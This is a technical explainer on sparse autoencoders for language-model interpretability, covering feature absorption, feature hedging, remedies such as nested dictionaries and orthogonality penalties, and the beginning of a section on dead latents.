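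Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a curved feature took many more latents than its subspace has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. None of these latents shows by itself that years form a continuous curve.

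Finding the group afterwards is difficult. Any two of four evenly spaced atoms on a circle are either perpendicular or opposite, so cosine similarity doesn't reveal that the four belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents on three known features, with only three latents per feature, and found that methods based on which latents fire together separated the groups better than cosine similarity did. They regard such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the firing patterns less clear.

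It is also uncertain whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" move a weekday's activation towards the previous and next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation about as much as the clock times did. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance away from the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

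In ordinary web text, weekday activations formed seven clusters with little between them. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the weekday circle, the model's output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly between days. If the model has only seven weekday states, a dictionary with one latent per day represents all of them and omits only their circular order. For a continuous concept, such a dictionary would replace gradual change with separate categories.

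## Why feature absorption occurs

Every token for the word "short" also starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without a feature for "starts with S". Such pairs are common because most concepts are special cases of broader ones. The broader concept is called the parent and the narrower one the child. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE's latent for the parent looks correct on most inputs but fails to activate on some that contain a child. On those inputs, the child's latent supplies the parent's direction as well as its own.

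### The latent that misses "short"

To find such gaps, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose correct label was known for every input, and they chose a token's first letter. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with some worked examples, then asked for the first letter of a single token and recorded the activation at that token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on one direction in the activations. They then took SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for this model, and in each one picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. They covered every layer, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

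None of the SAEs performed as well as the probes, and the kind of error depended on L0. When L0 was low, a letter's latent rarely fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. When L0 was high, it fired on most of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied from letter to letter.

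One SAE at layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The cosine similarity between this second latent's atom and the probe direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the similarity for the S latent's atom. But the second latent's activation on "short" is about five times the S latent's usual activation, so it adds about as much of the probe direction to the reconstruction as the S latent usually does.

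Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model uses this component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much this changed the degree to which the model favored the correct letter over the others. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe direction from that latent's atom before repeating the test, the effect almost disappeared. The information that "short" starts with S therefore passes through the part of the "short" latent's atom that lies along the S direction.

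This gap is easy to miss because people usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, and for the S latent all of those can be correct. Finding the missing cases requires a separate list of words that start with S. No such list exists for a concept like deception, so people could wrongly take a latent's failure to fire as a sign that deception is absent.

### Measuring absorption

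A missed token can have other causes, such as a threshold that is too high, so Chanin and colleagues count absorption in several steps.

1. They find all the latents that together represent a letter. In one SAE, for example, one latent responds to lowercase l and another to uppercase L. This is ordinary feature splitting, and it leaves both latents easy to interpret. They include an extra latent if it raises the F1 score of a small probe on the latents by more than 0.03.
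2. They collect the tokens that the original probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, they estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. They count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its atom has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction.

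The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that a wide range of values gives similar results. In the typical case they describe, the leading latent has an effect above 6 and all the others have effects well below 0.5.

The cosine threshold is weak evidence on its own. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where about one random direction in nine has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The metric therefore relies mainly on the test of the latent's effect, which doesn't establish that the effect comes from the S direction. Removing that direction settled the question for "short", but the metric doesn't include this check, so it could count some latents that affect the answer in another way.

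In other respects, the metric probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the parent's latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect. For later layers, Chanin and colleagues suggest a variant that measures each latent's contribution to the probe direction in the reconstruction, without testing the effect on the answer.

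Absorption occurred in every SAE the study tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, differed greatly between letters, and had no obvious pattern across layers. The study also trained its own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too. The Qwen SAEs used an L1 penalty, and the Llama SAEs used either an L1 penalty or TopK. These results show that absorption isn't specific to Gemma Scope, but they cover too few SAEs to show which activation rule leads to the most absorption.

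A separate editing experiment is consistent with this explanation. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a token's first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. The answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others, and editing worked better with the narrower SAEs. If a word's own latent encodes its first letter, switching off the letter's latent can't remove that information.

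### What absorption saves

Absorption can occur without superposition or a poor optimizer. Chanin and colleagues produced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one thing, making a feature active on 5% of inputs (the child) occur only with one active on 25% (the parent). The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but the parent's latent now fired only when the child was absent, and the child's atom pointed along the sum of the parent and child features.

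Feature absorption occurs because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let the parent and child directions be perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and let both features have strength 1 whenever they are active. The faithful dictionary has atoms p and c, while the absorbing dictionary has atoms p and (p + c)/√2. Both reconstruct every input exactly.

| Input | Faithful code | L1 | Absorbing code | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
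| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| p | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| p + c | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, √2) | 1.41 |

Absorption therefore reduces L1 by 0.59 and the number of active latents by one on every input with the child. In the four-feature experiment, the average L1 for the pair falls from 0.30 to 0.27, which was enough to change what the SAE learned. When atoms have length one and there is no offset, the L1 of a code is at least the length of the reconstruction. The absorbing codes reach this minimum on every input, so no other dictionary of this kind can have a lower L1 at zero error.

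The saving doesn't depend on the right angle. If the angle between p and c is θ, the vector p + c has length 2 cos(θ/2), so absorption saves

2 − 2 cos(θ/2)

The reduction in the sparsity penalty is 0.07 when the directions are 30 degrees apart, 0.27 at 60 degrees and 1 at 120 degrees, and it is zero only if they are parallel. For a perpendicular parent and child with strengths a and b, the reduction is a + b − √(a² + b²), which approaches a when the child is much stronger than the parent. The "short" latent is close to this limit. If the probe direction is the parent, a cosine similarity of 0.12 means that the child's part of the atom is about eight times as large as the parent's. Absorption then removes about 94% of the penalty for representing the parent.

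A one-layer encoder can achieve these savings because it can compute the absorbing codes. Suppose the parent's latent has the encoder row p − c and the child's latent has the row √2c. Their dot products with the input p are 1 and 0, and their dot products with p + c are 0 and √2, which match the codes in the table. Suitable rows also exist for any other angle between p and c, as long as the two aren't parallel, because a row can then have any chosen pair of dot products with them.

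In both latents, the encoder row now points in a different direction from the decoder atom. The parent's latent has the atom p and the row p − c, while the child's has the atom (p + c)/√2 and a row along c. The cosine similarity between row and atom is 0.71 for each. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, although other effects could also cause it.

Tied weights block the absorbing code here. The parent latent's encoder row must match its decoder atom, p, which has a dot product of 1 with p + c, so the latent also fires on that input. The absorbing dictionary would then reconstruct p + c as 2p + c, while the faithful one remains exact. But tied weights don't guarantee recovery even in this simple case. As in the earlier three-latent example, atoms rotated by 45 degrees, here (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2, also reconstruct both inputs exactly. Their average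 L1 is lower than the faithful dictionary's if the child is present on more than 41% of the parent's inputs.

### A downhill path

To explain why training reaches the better solution, Chanin and colleagues connect the two dictionaries by a series of small changes. Let δ be the fraction of the parent that the child's latent has absorbed, from 0 to 1. The parent's latent has the encoder row p − δc, and the child's atom points along c + δp. On p + c, the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's latent supplies the missing δp, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ.

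In their proof, the L1 cost of p + c along this path is 2 − δ, so it falls steadily from 2 to 1. This overstates the saving because the child's atom grows longer as δ increases, which makes L1 cheaper. If every atom has length one, the cost is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

It still falls continuously, from 2 to 1.41, and most steeply at the start. The faithful dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, so gradient descent that began exactly at the true features would move away from them.

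In TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, absorption can instead reduce the reconstruction error. TopK limits the number of active latents, so a code that needs fewer leaves room for other features. Chanin and colleagues tested this with BatchTopK on 12 perpendicular features. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. A faithful code needs an average of 2.14 active latents per input, but they set the limit at an average of two. The SAE learned an absorbing code, which needs only 1.90 and can therefore reconstruct everything within the limit. With a limit of three, both codes would fit, and the reconstruction error alone wouldn't favour absorption.

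JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, such as those in Gemma Scope, use one fewer active latent on each input where absorption turns off the parent latent. A small amount of absorption lowers the penalty only on inputs where the parent latent is already close to its threshold. If the parent feature's strength varies across inputs, some will usually be close enough, so training can still reach absorption gradually.

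### Varying strengths and imperfect hierarchies

Real features can vary in strength. The child's latent adds the parent and child in a fixed proportion, so it can't represent a parent whose strength changes independently of the child's. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 in the four-feature experiment, they found partial absorption, where the parent's latent fires weakly to make up the difference.

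| True strength of parent | True strength of child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent always supplies about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent supplies slightly too much, and the parent's latent stays at zero because it can't be negative. When the parent and child both have strength 1, the L1 penalty is 1.49, so the SAE keeps most of the reduction that full absorption would give.

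An L0 penalty discourages such corrections because it penalizes weakly and strongly active latents equally. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, a correction of size e lowers the total loss only if e² is greater than λ. For parent features whose strength varies little, JumpReLU SAEs should therefore tend to leave the parent latent completely inactive, which is the only kind of absorption that the standard metric counts.

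A hierarchy can also have exceptions, where the child sometimes occurs without the parent. The child's latent then adds a parent that isn't there. Suppose this happens on a share r of the child's inputs. If the latent keeps its full value on them, absorbing an amount δ adds δ² to the squared error each time, for an average of rδ² per input with the child. On the remaining inputs, the L1 penalty falls by

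λ(1 + δ − √(1 + δ²))

which is close to λδ when δ is small. For small δ, δ² is much smaller than δ, so a little absorption lowers the loss even when r is large. With r = 5%, the best δ is about 0.09 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.5 for λ = 0.1. With r = 0, there is no reconstruction cost, so full absorption is best however small λ is.

This calculation leaves out the offset b. With the best offset, a small amount of absorption lowers the loss only if the parent occurs more often on the child's inputs than on inputs in general. It therefore does not lower the loss for features that occur independently, which is consistent with their recovery in the four-feature experiment.

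Chanin and colleagues tested r = 5% and again found partial absorption. When both features were active, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1. It still fired whenever the parent was present, so it still correctly indicated whether the parent was there. But when the child occurred alone, the reconstruction included about 0.3 of the parent feature even though the parent was absent.

### Instability at every angle

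The calculations so far assume particular directions and strengths. Dorrell reaches a more general result by applying the convex-hull condition on latents to a parent and child such as "dog" and "labrador". When the "dog" latent is off, the "labrador" latent is always off too. For a pair like this, the condition becomes

1 − cos θ = 0

where θ is the angle between the two atoms. Only parallel atoms satisfy this, so an optimal dictionary can't contain a faithful parent and child at any other angle.

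The change that lowers the loss begins absorption by adding a little of the parent's atom to the child's atom and reducing the parent's latent to compensate. The parent's latent can fall because it is on whenever the child's latent is. For each unit of the parent's atom added to the child's, the L1 penalty on an input where the child's latent is 1 initially falls by 1 − cos θ. When the two atoms are at a right angle, this is 1, the same as the initial slope of the path from the faithful to the absorbing dictionary.

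Dorrell's argument holds even when features aren't perpendicular and their strengths vary, and it shows why absorption ends the instability. After full absorption, one latent means "dog but not labrador" and the other means "labrador". They never fire together, and mutually exclusive latents can satisfy the condition. Feature splitting also produces mutually exclusive latents, one for each breed, so Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category. If every dog in the data belongs to a breed with its own latent, the "dog" latent doesn't fire on any of them.

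This may explain why absorption increases with width. A narrow SAE may have no latent for "short", so nothing can absorb the first letter on that token. Each additional latent for a specific word adds another word on which the first-letter latent may fail to fire.

The condition assumes an L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly explain absorption in SAEs trained with TopK or JumpReLU. It also depends on a strict hierarchy. A child that sometimes occurs strongly without its parent can pass the test. The latents in the experiment with 5% exceptions would also pass, even though they had partly absorbed the parent.

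Neither argument settles which features the network has, because a network with two mutually exclusive features, one along p and one along p + c, would produce exactly the same activations as a network with a parent feature and a child feature. The absorbing dictionary explains those activations as well as the faithful one does, and is sparser. The reason to call it wrong comes from outside the training data. A probe finds one direction for "starts with S" across many words, and the model also uses the component along this direction when it processes "short".

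### Theorem 3.8 and what it leaves out

Tang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on activation patterns. In their example, a "dog" latent should respond to four breeds: Border Collie, Golden Retriever, Husky and German Shepherd. In the absorbing pattern, one latent responds only to Border Collies and the "dog" latent responds only to the other three breeds. According to their Theorem 3.8, if some encoder can produce a pattern in which each parent's latent fires on all of its sub-concepts, then every parent has at least one sub-concept that can be split off in this way, and some encoder can produce the new pattern too.

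The proof works by raising the threshold above which a latent fires. Suppose the "dog" latent fires above 0.5, and computes 0.6 for Border Collies and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the other breeds. Raising the threshold to 0.65 stops it from firing on Border Collies but not on the other breeds. A new latent with its row along the Border Collie direction can then detect that breed, because the row's dot product with every other feature is smaller. Tang and colleagues shrink the first latent's row as well as raising its threshold, but the idea is the same. The construction suits JumpReLU, whose thresholds can be positive, but it doesn't work for ReLU without an offset, as in their general model, because shrinking a row never changes which dot products are positive.

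Even where the construction works, it differs from the situation Chanin and colleagues found. In the theorem, "dog" is a set of breeds with no direction of its own. The breeds are the true features, so a latent that fires only on Border Collies has correctly recovered one of them, and the latent that mixes several breeds is less faithful. The theorem also concerns only the encoder. In the "short" example, the evidence for absorption is in the decoder, where the atom for "short" contains the S direction.

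The theorem doesn't show that training favours the absorbing pattern either. It assumes that an encoder can produce the original pattern and proves that an encoder can also produce the absorbing one, but it doesn't compare their losses. Tang and colleagues connect absorption to partial minima, but their theorem on partial minima would apply equally to both patterns, so it can't explain why SAEs end up with one and not the other.

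The approximate version of Tang and colleagues' loss can't be used to compare the faithful dictionary with the absorbing one. It gives zero weight to a child that never occurs without its parent, so both dictionaries have the same approximate loss, as does a dictionary with no latent for the child. Under their definition of a hierarchy, a parent is active exactly when at least one of its sub-concepts is. If the parent is also a true feature, neither it nor any sub-concept ever occurs alone, so the approximate loss gives the whole hierarchy zero weight. The approximation also assumes that features are independent, which a hierarchy rules out.

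Using the exact reconstruction error would bring the child feature back, but with ReLU both dictionaries in the table have zero error. The L1 penalty, or a limit on the number of active latents, separates them. The sparsity saving therefore explains the incentive for absorption, and Dorrell's condition extends this explanation to other angles and strengths. The explanation also fits the higher absorption rates in SAEs with a lower L0. Theorem 3.8 shows only that an encoder can leave a gap in a latent's responses, which the rows p − c and √2c already show for the case that Chanin and colleagues observed.

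## Reducing feature absorption and what it costs

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty because the parent's latent can stay inactive while the child's atom supplies the parent's direction. A remedy can penalize this inactivity, penalize atoms that overlap, or change the encoder so that training no longer leads towards the absorbing code. The remedy that scores best on the first-letter test introduces a different error, in which latents mix correlated features.

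### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several dictionary sizes. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum covers all the chosen sizes.

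Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. On the input p + c, that dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires, because only c is missing. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the parent's latent does not fire and the error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents in the full dictionary, but it now increases the error in the small one.

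Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with five nested dictionary sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Each letter needed one latent on average instead of three. However, the reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

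The nested SAEs also isolated concepts better on two tests. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as professions confounded with gender, then deletes the latents for gender and measures how well the classifier identifies professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, however, that nesting doesn't guarantee that every training run learns the same features.

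### Feature hedging

Nesting works as intended only if a dictionary with no room for the child feature still represents the parent correctly. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that it doesn't, because when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, its latents mix correlated features. They call this feature hedging.

Let the parent occur alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on another 10%, and give the SAE a single latent with tied weights. If its atom is tilted by an angle φ from p towards c, the squared error is sin²φ on p and 1 − sin 2φ on p + c. The average is

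0.3 sin²φ + 0.1(1 − sin 2φ)

At φ = 0, the latent matches the parent and the error is 0.10. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the tilt is about 17 degrees. Tilting makes the reconstruction of p slightly worse but recovers part of the child. The child never occurs without the parent, so the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as before, and a sparsity penalty barely affects this result.

Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on a parent feature active on 25% of inputs and a child feature active on a fifth of those. The child's component in the latent was about a quarter as large as the parent's. The same calculation predicts a ratio of 0.24.

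In absorption, the parent and child features both have latents, and sparsity pressure causes the error. The parent's atom stays correct, but its encoder row tilts away from the child's direction. In hedging, only one of the two features has a latent, and reconstruction error causes that latent to mix in the other feature, tilting both its encoder row and its atom. Absorption increases with dictionary width, while hedging decreases.

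Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the missing feature occurred more often with the represented one than without it, but sometimes occurred alone, a strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing and a weak one didn't. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

### Trading one error for the other

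The example now has a second latent, and the first latent alone forms a nested dictionary. The table compares three dictionaries on the same inputs. The faithful and absorbing dictionaries are those from the explanation of absorption. The hedging dictionary has tied weights, and both of its atoms are rotated by 9 degrees, which turns the first towards the child feature. The loss is the full dictionary's reconstruction error plus 0.1 times its L1 norm, and nesting adds the reconstruction error of the first latent alone.

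| Dictionary | Error of latent 1 alone | Error of both latents | L1 | Loss without nesting | Loss with nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.100 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Absorbing | 0.200 | 0 | 0.441 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Hedging | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.494 | 0.057 | 0.133 |

Without nesting, the absorbing dictionary has the lowest loss. With nesting, the hedging dictionary does. The faithful one comes second both times.

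Giving the nested error less weight reduces the tilt. At a weight of 0.25, the best tilt in this example is about 4 degrees, and full absorption still has a higher loss than the faithful dictionary. Chanin and colleagues propose such weights because hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE.

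Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with five nested sizes on Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by a constant factor at each step down in dictionary size. A factor of about 0.75 gave better results than equal weights or no nesting on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few latents, and absorption stayed low. SCR scores were better with higher factors, which they can't fully explain. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance the two errors for every group of features.

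One way to measure hedging in a trained SAE is to add 64 latents and continue training. If the old atoms contained parts of the features that the new latents now represent, training should remove those parts. The hedging degree is the distance the old atoms move within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the distance they move within a space spanned by random directions. In one SAE, a single added latent responded to style sheets in HTML. The existing latent that lost the most of the added latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets.

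On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero at 65,536. The smallest nested dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was strong. Their absorption rate of 0.05 doesn't rule out hedging, because the first-letter metric counts only tokens on which the parent's latents don't fire, and a hedged latent still fires.

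### Penalizing overlap between atoms

In the absorbing dictionary, the atoms p and (p + c)/√2 have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with zero for the corresponding atoms in the faithful one. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty on overlap to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE. The penalty is the square of each atom's largest cosine similarity with another atom, averaged over the dictionary. Comparing every pair of the 65,536 atoms would take about two billion comparisons per step, so the method randomly divides the atoms into eight groups at each step and compares only atoms in the same group.

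The penalty reduced absorption by 65%, from about 0.26 to about 0.09, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 70. The layer 20 results allow a comparison with nesting.

| SAE (layer 20, L0 of 70) | Variance explained | Absorption rate | SCR score | Average similarity to nearest atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.354 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.385 | 0.148 |
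| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.322 | 0.112 |

The orthogonality penalty reduces explained variance less than a quarter as much as nesting does, but it leaves more absorption and improves SCR less. It also avoids most of the training time that nesting adds. Korznikov and colleagues found that computing the penalty only every fifth step worked about as well.

A penalty on cosine similarity should work least well when the child feature is much stronger than the parent. The atom for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 to the first-letter direction, but this was enough to supply the whole first-letter signal. In OrtSAE, the average atom is almost that close to its nearest neighbour, so the penalty can hardly distinguish this kind of absorption from ordinary crowding. The penalty also pushes atoms apart when the true features overlap, which would make those atoms less accurate.

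Other versions penalize different overlaps. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes the sum of the squared inner products of all pairs of atoms. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes overlap between one latent's encoder row and another latent's atom at the top level of a hierarchical SAE. This second penalty wouldn't prevent absorption in the example. The absorbing encoder rows, p − c and √2c, are each perpendicular to the other latent's atom, so the penalty is zero for both the absorbing and the faithful dictionaries.

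### Tied weights

Tied weights rule out the absorbing code, as the earlier example showed. *Broken Latents*, a post from the team behind the absorption study, compares tied and ordinary SAEs. With four independent features and eight latents, the ordinary SAE learned a duplicate latent and a latent for a combination of two features. The tied SAE learned exactly the four features, and its other latents died. The tied SAE did the same when one feature was the parent of two others.

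The results changed in the next test, where the SAE had only five latents for 20 perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the tied SAE perfectly represented the five that contributed most to the squared error. When two of those five became children of a feature that had no latent, each child's latent took on part of the missing parent and a negative amount of the other child, an effect called hedging. An orthogonality penalty wouldn't have corrected this, because the mixed atoms were already perpendicular.

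Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed patterns that looked like absorption. The toy test with too few latents is probably more relevant, since even very wide dictionaries seem to miss features of a language model. The post gives no absorption score for these SAEs, so we can't compare them with nested or orthogonal ones.

### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single-pass encoder with matching pursuit, an older sparse coding method. The encoder starts with the whole activation as its residual. It selects the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest, uses that inner product as the latent's value, subtracts the atom scaled by that value, and repeats. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just selected.

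This doesn't make the absorbing code impossible. Given the atoms p and (p + c)/√2, matching pursuit encodes p + c with the child's latent alone and leaves no residual. But it can remove the downhill path that leads there. Along that path, the child's atom points towards c + δp, and δ rises from 0 to 1. On p + c, two steps of matching pursuit select first the child's latent and then the parent's, and leave a squared error of

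δ²(1 − δ)² / (1 + δ²)²

The error is zero at δ = 0 and δ = 1 and about 0.04 at δ = ½, so it would have to rise before training that starts near the true features could reach absorption. With only one step, the error is (1 − δ)²/(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 1 to 0 as δ increases. Matching pursuit should therefore resist absorption only if it has enough steps for all the active features.

Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on a synthetic hierarchy of 20 features, in which three of 11 parents had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features didn't have. Matching pursuit was the only method that recovered both the separate levels and the overlaps between siblings when those overlaps were moderate, but it also failed when they were strong.

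Matching pursuit reconstructed better than the other SAEs at equal sparsity on four vision models, but its encoder has to run its steps in sequence, up to 40 of them for 40 active latents. Its dictionaries had more overlap between atoms than those of standard SAEs, although the atoms it selected together overlapped less. Costa and colleagues warn that the method is greedy and may work poorly for features without a hierarchy. Their evidence on absorption comes from the synthetic hierarchy, so it is weaker than the first-letter results for nesting and orthogonality penalties.

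*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) alters the training text, which none of the remedies above does. It disrupts patterns of co-occurrence in the text and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

### When L0 is too low

Limiting the number of active latents too tightly causes the same kind of mixing as having too few latents. For example, suppose an SAE has one latent for each of two perpendicular features but can use only one latent per input. Each feature is active alone on 10% of inputs, and both are active on another 5%. If the atoms match the features exactly, inputs with both features have a squared error of 1, and the average over all inputs is 0.05. Tilting each atom 13 degrees towards the other feature lowers that average to 0.038. The tilt that minimizes the error grows as the features occur together more often.

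*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this in a toy model whose inputs have 11 active features on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and those for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many correct latents. The milder effect of too high an L0 may depend on the data, since setting k too high sharply reduced recovery in the earlier synthetic experiment with 128 features.

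A strong sparsity penalty can also merge a whole family of features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study inputs on which k children of one parent are active together, such as several kinds of fruit, with a residual of size α for each child. They find that one shared latent is cheaper than separate ones when the L0 penalty λ is above

α²k/(k − 1)

Comparing the losses gives the same boundary: the shared latent adds λ plus an error of kα², while separate latents add kλ. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the children's latents disappear, whereas in the first-letter case the parent's latent stops firing.

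The two-feature example suggests a way to detect an L0 that is too low. The true features are perpendicular, but the tilted atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.45. Researchers could train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare how much the atoms within each SAE overlap. If the overlap falls clearly as L0 rises, the lower values were probably too low. Absorption and true overlap between features also raise these similarities, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

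### Looking for absorption without labels

The first-letter test needs a list of correct answers, which most concepts don't have. *Broken Latents* suggests looking instead at how strongly a latent fires. In its toy models, the histogram of a latent's activations had one peak if the latent matched a single feature and several if it mixed features. A mixed latent fired strongly on its main feature and weakly when the missing parent occurred alone.

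The post turns this into a training method that penalizes a latent for any overlap with activations on which it fires at less than 70% of its recent maximum. The method restored the true features in the first toy model, but in another the SAE lost the parent feature entirely, even though that feature contributed most to the squared error. The method has so far not worked well on real language models, possibly because the peaks overlap there.

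Researchers have also tried to find absorption by comparing the effects of latents. If the "short" latent has absorbed part of "starts with S", the two latents never fire on the same token, but both should affect a first-letter latent in an SAE at a later layer. The researchers deleted latents one at a time in a Gemma Scope SAE, recorded the changes in the later SAE, and searched for pairs that had similar effects but never fired together.

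This failed in practice. The similarity scores didn't separate into two groups, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range. Some pairs were unrelated, and others did fire together on prompts written to activate both. Single-token latents were also a problem, because latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, even without absorption. In theory, the method could also miss absorption if the later SAE has absorbed the same pair, because that SAE would have no common latent for both to affect.

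Chanin and colleagues suggested that a mismatch between a latent's encoder row and its atom is a possible sign of absorption. This mismatch is easier to compute, and it might also help distinguish absorption from hedging, which tilts both the row and the atom.

### Choosing a remedy

L0 is worth checking first because too low a value can distort every latent and makes the other symptoms harder to interpret.

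| Symptom | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms overlap much less when L0 is raised | L0 is too low | Raise L0 |
| A general latent misses particular words, and their latents carry its direction | Absorption | Use nested dictionaries, or an orthogonality penalty if reconstruction matters more |
| Existing atoms change when new latents are added | Hedging | Widen the dictionary |
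| The same change, mainly in the smallest nested dictionary | Hedging caused by nesting | Enlarge that dictionary or reduce its weight in the loss |
| One latent has several peaks in its values | Mixed features | Widen the dictionary, then check L0 again |

Someone who has labelled examples of a concept and only needs to detect that concept may not need these changes. Chanin and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which simple linear probes detected concepts better than SAEs did, even with very few training examples.

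## Why neurons die and how to keep them alive

A wider dictionary reduces hedging only if the added latents learn something. Dead neurons, the latents that never fire, can make up most of a dictionary. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs of one design on many networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. If 70% of the latents in a 32,000-latent dictionary are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Latents die for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

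### Why a silent latent stays silent

Under ReLU, a latent with a negative value outputs zero, and a small change to its encoder row or its entry in the offset c leaves the output at zero. The latent therefore gets no gradient, like the silent latent in the earlier partial minimum. If this happens on every training input, the latent's own weights never change. Under TopK, a latent can also stay silent because its positive values never rank among the k largest. Under JumpReLU, a latent stays silent if its values never pass its threshold.

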